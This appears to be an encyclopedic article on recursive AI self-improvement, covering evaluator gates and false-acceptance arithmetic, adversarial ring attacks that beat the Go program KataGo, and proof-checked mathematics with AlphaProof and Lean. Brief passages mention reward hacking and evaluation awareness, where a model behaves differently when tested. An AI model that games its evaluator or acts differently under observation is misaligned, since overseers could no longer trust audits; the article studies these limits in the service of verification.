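# Recursive self-improvement towards superhuman ability in particular domains, and how to verify what a self-improving system has become

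## How an AI system can improve itself, and why the evaluator matters

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or helps to build its successor, and the improved version is then better at making the next improvement. The idea is decades older than any machine that could attempt it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes how parts of it had become engineering practice by 2026. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, revise their own instructions, train on text they generated, and write most of the new code at Anthropic, one of the companies that build them. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. They also have few ways to find out what kind of system the process has produced, and each round of changes can make the last inspection out of date.

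### The parts of the loop

Self-improvement methods repeat a cycle. A proposer, usually a language model, suggests a change to the system, such as a new line in its instructions or another round of training. An evaluator scores the changed version; the evaluator may be a set of tests, a program that checks proofs, another model or a person. A rule called the gate then decides whether to keep the change by comparing the result with the current version, and the version that is kept runs the next round. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this whole mechanism the "improver" in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, and stress that a system can get better at its tasks while its improver stays the same.

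In a small example from *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent (a language model that works step by step with tools) read the notes from 16 of its earlier runs and wrote four pieces of advice for itself, including a warning not to repeat searches that the notes already covered. With the advice, it scored 0.944 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the current version, and both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on a second set. The gate still rejected the change because the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run, and the limit was 1.5 times. Someone had to decide beforehand what would count as an improvement, and a higher score was only part of that definition.

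### Good's argument, and two distinctions

The argument that such a cycle could run away comes from the statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations drop that condition, though The Decoder's excerpt from the novelist Vernor Vinge's essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, includes it. Good thought such a machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century,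 but in the paper's abstract he declined to guess what principles the later, machine-designed machines would devise.

Good's argument requires recursive improvement, in which a system gets "better at getting better" (Yampolskiy, 2015), and not just repeated improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more passes. The program has improved itself without becoming better at finding improvements.

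Most self-improvement so far is bounded, meaning that a fixed method improves a system against a fixed external test. For example, a Go program that learns by playing against itself follows a learning rule that its programmers wrote. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts methods by the part that stays fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, keeps its learning rule. Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, changes that rule but keeps the rule for changing it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study bounded improvement. They call a loop "open-ended" only if it also rewrites its own standard of what counts as better.

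In principle, one can measure recursion by comparing a successor with the version that produced it, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes. If the producer needed 100 hours of computing for a certain gain, the successor must make a comparable further gain in fewer hours, or a larger one in the same 100. The gain must be a further one because reaching an old level faster does not make the next level easier to reach. Each version in a chain must pass this comparison under the same measurement. The system that improves can be a whole laboratory rather than a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together.

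Self-improvement may produce ability that is general or limited to particular domains. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument in steps, from human-level AI to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and then to superintelligence, which exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers notes that the argument depends on intelligence being a single quantity that can be compared across systems. Without that assumption, a system may be far better than the best humans in one domain, and nothing follows about its ability in others. Evaluators differ from field to field, which is a reason to expect this narrow superintelligence first.

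### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues arrange evaluators in four levels, from the most reliable to the least.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers; type systems, which rule out certain errors in a program before it runs | Covers only what someone can state formally |
| Execution feedback | Running a program against tests; benchmarks | A wrong program can pass every test |
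| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | Limited by the judge's own competence, and open to gaming |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its answer, or agreement among its own answers | The easiest of all to game |

A verifier, in the strict sense, never accepts a wrong answer to the question it was given. It doesn't check whether the question was stated correctly, so a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem. Evaluators further down the table cover more kinds of work but guarantee less about any of it.

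The survey's central finding is that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, with the strongest results in systems evaluated by proof checkers and running code and the weakest in systems that evaluate themselves. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that tested self-evaluation directly. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of change from round to round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

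Chen and colleagues call the finding a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and they also raise a confounder. Many researchers choose mathematics and programming because experiments there are quick, so the strong results may partly reflect how much attention these fields get. A good evaluator also does not guarantee success. The survey cites training runs on programming tasks in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was based on actually checking whether the answers were correct.

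### What a small error rate does

Arithmetic explains a good part of the pattern. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 changes to itself, 100 of them are improvements, and the evaluator accepts 90% of those 100. If it also accepts 5% of the other 9,900, then 495 changes that aren't improvements get through, and only about 15% of the 585 accepted changes are improvements. If it accepts only 0.01% of those 9,900, about one gets through, and about 99% of the accepted changes are improvements.

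In general, if a share *p* of proposals are improvements, and the gate accepts a fraction *a* of those and a fraction *b* of the rest, then the share of accepted changes that are improvements is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When improvements are rare, the share of accepted changes that are real improvements depends mostly on *b*, the false acceptance rate. Accepting every real improvement instead of 90% would raise that share from 15% to only 17%, whereas halving the false acceptances would raise it to 27%. Proposing ten times as many changes would not affect it. Each accepted change becomes part of the version that runs the next round, so bad changes stay in the system unless somebody finds them.

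False-acceptance rates of several percent are realistic. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, scored 80 recorded attempts at airline customer-service tasks in several ways, using a program that inspects the booking database as the main reference. A language-model judge approved 10% of the failed attempts and rejected 21% of the successful ones. A comparison with a list of expected actions approved 21% of the failures. These error rates are for task attempts rather than changes to a system, but if the gate in the example above had the judge's error rates, only about 7% of the changes it accepted would be real improvements. The judge's four false approvals all came from one task, which suggests a systematic error that asking the judge again would not remove.

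An evaluator can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi examined a gate on their own company's platform that was supposed to mark down training data dominated by a few examples. People had trusted the gate because it always produced a score, but that score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, and it was still 0.250 when Wang and Qi deleted every mention of the problem from the gate's instructions.

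The most common gate, "keep it if the score went up", does badly even when the test is fair. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models collect edits to their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems, and scored each edit on the same 40 questions. A separate set of 120 questions, which the gate never used, showed which edits had helped. When the proposals included one planted improvement, 30 to 42% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and this rose to 72 to 100% when no real improvement was available, because the gate accepted edits whose scores had risen by chance. A stricter gate compared the old and new versions question by question and waited for enough evidence before accepting an edit. It accepted only the planted improvement. When ZayxShawn made that improvement smaller, however, the stricter gate gained less than the common one, 14 percentage points against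 18.

Better statistics remove luck, but they cannot fix a test that wrong answers can pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied generating programs until one passes its tests. Some wrong programs also pass, which limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used, and the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced this relationship on three sets of programming problems.

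### Why some fields move first

The same calculation gives different results in different fields. Mathematics has proof checkers, which almost never accept a wrong proof. Software has tests, which miss some errors but run automatically. A laboratory experiment can be an excellent evaluator but can take weeks. For an essay, the best available evaluator is often a judge.

An evaluator's speed and cost matter as much as its accuracy, because the loop in the example runs about 111 evaluations for every real improvement it keeps. The gate in *Infinity Machine* took 57 minutes to grade its one candidate and cost $8.22. At that rate, grading ten thousand candidates one after another would take thirteen months and cost about $82,000. If each evaluation required an experiment lasting weeks, no one could run the loop in this form.

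In research, running an experiment is largely checkable, but direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust, mostly is not. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into judging proposed directions and deciding which questions to ask. Judging a proposed direction resembles verification, and twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic when tested on 1,099 research proposals with known reviewers' scores. Deciding which questions to ask comes before any evaluator is used, so ranking evaluators does not help with it.

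### Checking the output and checking the system

A proof that passes a sound checker is correct, whatever produced it. Checking an output in this way establishes only that one particular result is right. Checking the system means establishing what it can do and how it will behave in cases nobody has yet seen, and a long record of correct outputs is weaker evidence of this than it may seem. The system may have reached its answers by a method that fails on other problems. Chen and colleagues cite agents that found the right answer in a physics simulation while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. The system may also have learned reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the designers wanted the measure to capture.

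Repeated changes can cause losses that an inspection of the final system would miss. In *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a language model repeatedly edited the instructions for several kinds of reasoning task. With a gate based only on the average score, performance on one kind of task dropped badly at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final version, but users of a live system would have encountered it.

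Checking each kind of task separately helps only if the gate compares each new version with the starting version. If it allows a two-point loss against the current version instead, the losses can add up to twenty points over ten rounds. Hamm and Zhang prove that comparison with the starting version limits the total loss to the tolerance plus measurement error, however many changes the gate accepts. None of their 30 runs with that rule lost a category. However, the rule makes the loop accept fewer changes, and the guarantee covers only the categories tested.

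It also helps if the improver cannot edit the gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes such a gate, with a rule that was machine-checked on all 72 combinations of inputs it can receive. Under this gate, a small model went from 20% to 70% on held-out questions. The check covers only the gate's rule, so a model that passes is still as hard to examine as before.

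To check what a model has become, developers test it on unfamiliar cases and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They may also carry out an alignment audit, an investigation of whether the model has unintended goals or habits. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine all of these methods because the model may then behave differently than it does in use. Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical literature on how to determine what a whole training loop is and is not improving.

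## Go: superhuman play with an undetected weakness

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and within days was far stronger than earlier programs that had beaten the best human players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game suits self-improvement because a computer can score a finished game exactly, with very little computation. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can find perfect play by checking them all.

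DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, began by imitating expert human games. In March 2016, one version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero instead started from random moves and the rules of the game.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The search then looks ahead. It tries out sequences of moves, applies the network to the positions they lead to, and spends more of its steps on moves that continue to look good. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the learning loop:

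1. The program plays a game against itself, running 1,600 search steps (about 0.4 seconds) before each move.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. By imitating the search, the network learns to suggest immediately what previously took 1,600 steps to find. A search that starts from these better suggestions can then find better moves still. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

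(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's forecast of it, *π* is the search's preference for a move and *p* is the network's probability for that move. The squared difference penalises wrong forecasts, and the sum, which runs over all moves, penalises disagreement with the search. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, *θ*, small, which discourages it from memorising particular games.

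After every 1,000 training updates, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A network exactly as good as the current best would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. Whichever network was best after the test produced the next 25,000 training games.

DeepMind ran the loop twice. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network and took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Each round of the loop brought only a small improvement, according to DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver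 and Hassabis, 2017).

Training on human games produced a weaker player than self-play did. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the work, recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own variations, which professionals now study.

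### Why this was bounded self-improvement

One part of the loop resembles recursion, since a stronger network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from. But the rules, the scoring, the network's design, the training formula and the 55% gate all stayed the same while the program improved. For the 40-day run, DeepMind retuned the search settings using the network from the three-day run, so an earlier version helped to set up a later one. However, the retuning used a separate optimisation method, and playing Go better didn't make the program better at designing Go programs. DeepMind's later AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go by self-play, and other researchers have since adapted self-play to mathematics and coding, but in each case people made the changes.

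The program that scored finished games was a nearly ideal verifier, but it determined only who had won each one. The gate tested whether the new network could beat the previous best, which had learned from much the same games. Neither check could show whether a very different kind of opponent would beat the new network.

There was some reason to hope that this wouldn't matter, because in idealised forms of self-play a player provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If the player has a weakness, its opponent learns to win by exploiting it, and the player then learns to correct it. Actual training only approximates this process. Nobody can compute the best possible reply to a Go program, but researchers can train an opponent to look for a good one.

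### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play. By the time of the study, its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

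Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, starting from a random network, in games against frozen versions of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone with a copy of the program can run the network on any position in this way, and doing so doesn't require access to its weights. Because the opponent would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

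The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

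They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new opponent found a much more serious weakness. Training this opponent took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table gives its results against the unpatched KataGo, with the opponent using 600 search steps per move.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
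| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move. More search helps against the attack but doesn't stop it, and searching ten million steps takes over an hour per move even on a very good home computer. The attack's win rate at ten million steps was measured over only 50 games, so it could plausibly be between 58% and 84%.

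The opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. But the opponent isn't a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If Wang and colleagues had trained a better Go program, it would have beaten the amateurs too. Some researchers had argued that such circles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger.

### Groups that form a ring

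The attack depends on KataGo's stones forming a closed ring. The opponent first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to rescue its stones but doesn't take them, because its network evaluates the ring as safe. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the whole ring.

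Wu has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, which works on ordinary groups but fails on large rings. Such rings decide very few normal games, so self-play did little to correct this rule. Go programmers had noticed, in test positions, that networks of this kind misjudge ring-shaped groups. But as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had found a way to win by exploiting this, even though many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years for practice and game analysis.

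Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, and a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. This helps to locate the fault, but they knew which positions to compare only because the trained opponent had already found them.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, then studied the opponent's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Playing under normal conditions on a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used ring attacks to beat other leading programs, including Leela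 Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The computer opponent won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training, because its play relied on replies like KataGo's. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it to a new program.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. A version of KataGo from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original opponent with only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move, still by capturing rings.

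In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair again after more training, along with two of their own. They judged each repaired program by training new opponents against it, because a program that beats the old opponent may have learned to beat only that one.

By then, Wu's repair had received more than twice as much training, and the share of games that started from prepared positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. A new ring opponent still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 steps per move. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent, which beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and the rules then forbid the recapture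 it needs. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 steps, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest opponent, and the opponent then learned to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the opponent and the rest were ordinary self-play, which preserved its general skill. The final KataGo beat nearly every earlier opponent but often lost to the last one, which built its rings around a smaller group. Human players find these variations much the same and about equally easy to defend against.

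They also thought the type of network might be at fault. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small neighbouring patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but also lost to rings, and even the original opponent, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it. They concluded that convolutional networks aren't the cause, and that self-play is a likely remaining explanation, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore certain positions.

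| Program | Win rate of a new ring opponent at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies both studies, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues. These figures don't show which repairs worked better, because a different opponent attacked each program. The figure for May 2024 may be higher only because the later opponent was better.

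The repairs made attacks harder. None of these opponents matched the original one, which had won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million steps. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness, but the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

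*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid convolutional-transformer network against the ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues describe this kind of hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's training has also continued, so its 2026 versions may be harder to beat than any in the table, but no published test appears to show that the weakness is gone.

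### How much the weakness matters

KataGo remains extremely strong against anyone who plays normally. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a two-stone head start in every game, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Despite these advantages, people in the Go world had thought that a single win would be a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two by protecting his initial lead and avoiding fights, and neither account mentions ring attacks.

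The best human player needed a start of two stones against KataGo, while Pelrine, using the ring attack, could give a KataGo bot nine. The versions and settings differed, but no plausible difference between them explains a gap that large. Shin's match is evidence of average strength, or how well a program does against the opponents it usually meets, whereas Pelrine's games are evidence of worst-case reliability, or how well it does against whichever opponent is best at beating it.

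A high average win rate is weak evidence about a program's worst case. If one opponent in 100,000 plays for a ring and always wins, the program's overall win rate falls by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a 400-game gate with the same mix of opponents would include such a game only about once in 250 uses. Longer testing doesn't solve the problem. If a program plays three million games without a certain failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than one in a million games of the same kind, but an opponent who knows about it can cause it in nearly every game.

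The attackers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which was arguably unfair, since a human champion might also turn out to have exploitable habits under those conditions. But a champion who lost a large ring would watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. Beginners can also easily learn to avoid this mistake. No Go player is perfect, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots. Tseng and colleagues therefore require only that a robust program avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and that beating it require substantial resources. None of the repaired programs met this standard.

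It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier cases to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and they already train by playing against an opponent. The evidence covers one game and one family of training methods, so it can't establish how common such weaknesses are elsewhere. It does show that a system can be superhuman on average and still be unreliable in some cases.

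Tests of a self-improving system should include a search for failures as well as the usual comparison with the previous version. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains, a limit that also applies to alignment audits of language models. For example, one new opponent won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096, and further training of the opponent didn't help. Someone who had tried only that attack could have concluded that 4,096 steps made the program safe, yet the last opponent from the arms race won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps.

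## Mathematics and laboratory science: why checkable fields move first

The final score of a Go game shows who won, but not how the winner would do against a different opponent. A mathematical proof covers every case its theorem describes, and a computer can check every step. Mathematics therefore gives a self-improving system the most reliable evaluator of any field, and by December 2026 AI had settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Laboratory science also has good evaluators, but their results can take weeks to arrive.

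### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. It treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, the proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a short function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the function returns the right type of object. Proofs of hard theorems work the same way, but they can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

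People usually build these objects with tactics, small programs that each carry out one step, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a goal into two parts. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished object. A reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel and three standard axioms, or basic assumptions. Programmers have written separate kernels in different languages, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

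### AlphaProof's training loop

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies the method of AlphaGo Zero to Lean. A position is a list of what remains to prove, and a move is a tactic. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search tries the suggestions. The system loses one point for every tactic it uses, which rewards short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because every part must be proved.

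Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a system that learns to prove theorems needs a large supply of different problems. People had written very few in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them from ordinary language. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. The network first learned from 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. After that, the main loop began:

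1. A scheduler picks a statement and randomly asks for either a proof or a disproof. It prefers new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.
2. AlphaProof searches until it finishes or runs out of its computing allowance, which grows after each failure.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the tactics that appeared in successful proofs and disproofs, and ignores failed attempts.

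The translator got only 60% of a test set of 50 olympiad problems right, but mistranslations do little harm in this loop, because a statement that differs from the original problem is still something to prove or disprove. AlphaProof also helped to improve the translator. For problems that experts had already translated, a version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the experts'. The translations it proved equivalent were added to the translator's training examples, which grew from about 7,000 to 70,000. DeepMind then used the improved translator to produce more problems for AlphaProof.

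Here two systems improved each other's training, which comes closer to recursion than anything in AlphaGo Zero. But people designed the exchange, and the learning rule and Lean stayed fixed, so it was still bounded self-improvement. The translation work used about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof used to learn from the results.

For each of the hardest problems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains further on them before returning to the original. The table shows how many problems it solved with different amounts of computing. The Putnam is a competition for university students.

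| Average computing per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first but solves only about twice as many problems, or slightly fewer than that. A perfect verifier ensures that more search never produces more false proofs, but it doesn't make the search efficient.

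At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than the students had. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the unreliable automatic translator.

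Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. AlphaProof solved 20% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33% of its translations were correct, compared with 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory. These results fit the idea that progress depends on how easily people or programs can state a problem formally, although AlphaProof may also find combinatorics harder for other reasons.

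### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Many practical problems call for a better program, and a computer can often score a candidate by running it. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for such programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its search as a form of artificial evolution. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions, and those with high scores are then changed further.

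DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to speed up Gemini's training. Training a language model involves multiplying huge grids of numbers, which chips handle in smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the grids. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimise such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

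The two percentages show why this loop did not produce runaway improvement. If speeding up the routine by 23% saves 1% of training time, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time, and even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Engineers would need about 69 separate savings of 1% to halve the training time, and they have probably found some of the easiest already. Finishing training 1% sooner also doesn't make a model better at finding the next saving, unless its developers use the saved computing to make it more capable. The faster engineering may matter more, because it shortens every later round.

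Users must also work out what the evaluator should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Once they had written the evaluator, each check took little effort, but people in a field without a ready-made evaluator have to do this work first.

### Mathematical results of 2026

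In 2026 the most striking results came from language models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In May, OpenAI announced that a chatbot had solved the 80-year-old "unit distance" conjecture in geometry after a simple request. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had found it without AI.

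By August, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten open problems. People used the model to write up the arguments, and it then translated them into Lean, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The list in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* includes a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Lean checked arguments that Astra had already found, whereas AlphaProof had needed Lean at every step of its search.

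A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. By 2024 researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.371. Many expected it to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has *n*² entries.

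The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI released a proof that methods can reach this value on 2 October 2026, and a proof that none can beat it on 24 November. Maier (2026) explains the second proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof starts by supposing that some method does beat 9/4. One could then use that method to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But another part of the proof shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

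Mathematicians checked the first result by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system where addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work as usual. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result to other researchers. The proof of the second result is newer and much longer, at 111 pages, and the evidence that it is correct comes mainly from Lean.

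The Lean theorem states that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof's 257,771 lines of code and ran the result through two separate kernels, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). OpenAI's paper goes further than the Lean theorem by allowing methods that use division and by giving a minimum number of operations for each size of matrix, not just the exponent. The difference over division is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

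**The invariant subspace problem** is about linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, the axis of a rotation is invariant. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every operator on a Hilbert space that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points come arbitrarily close to.

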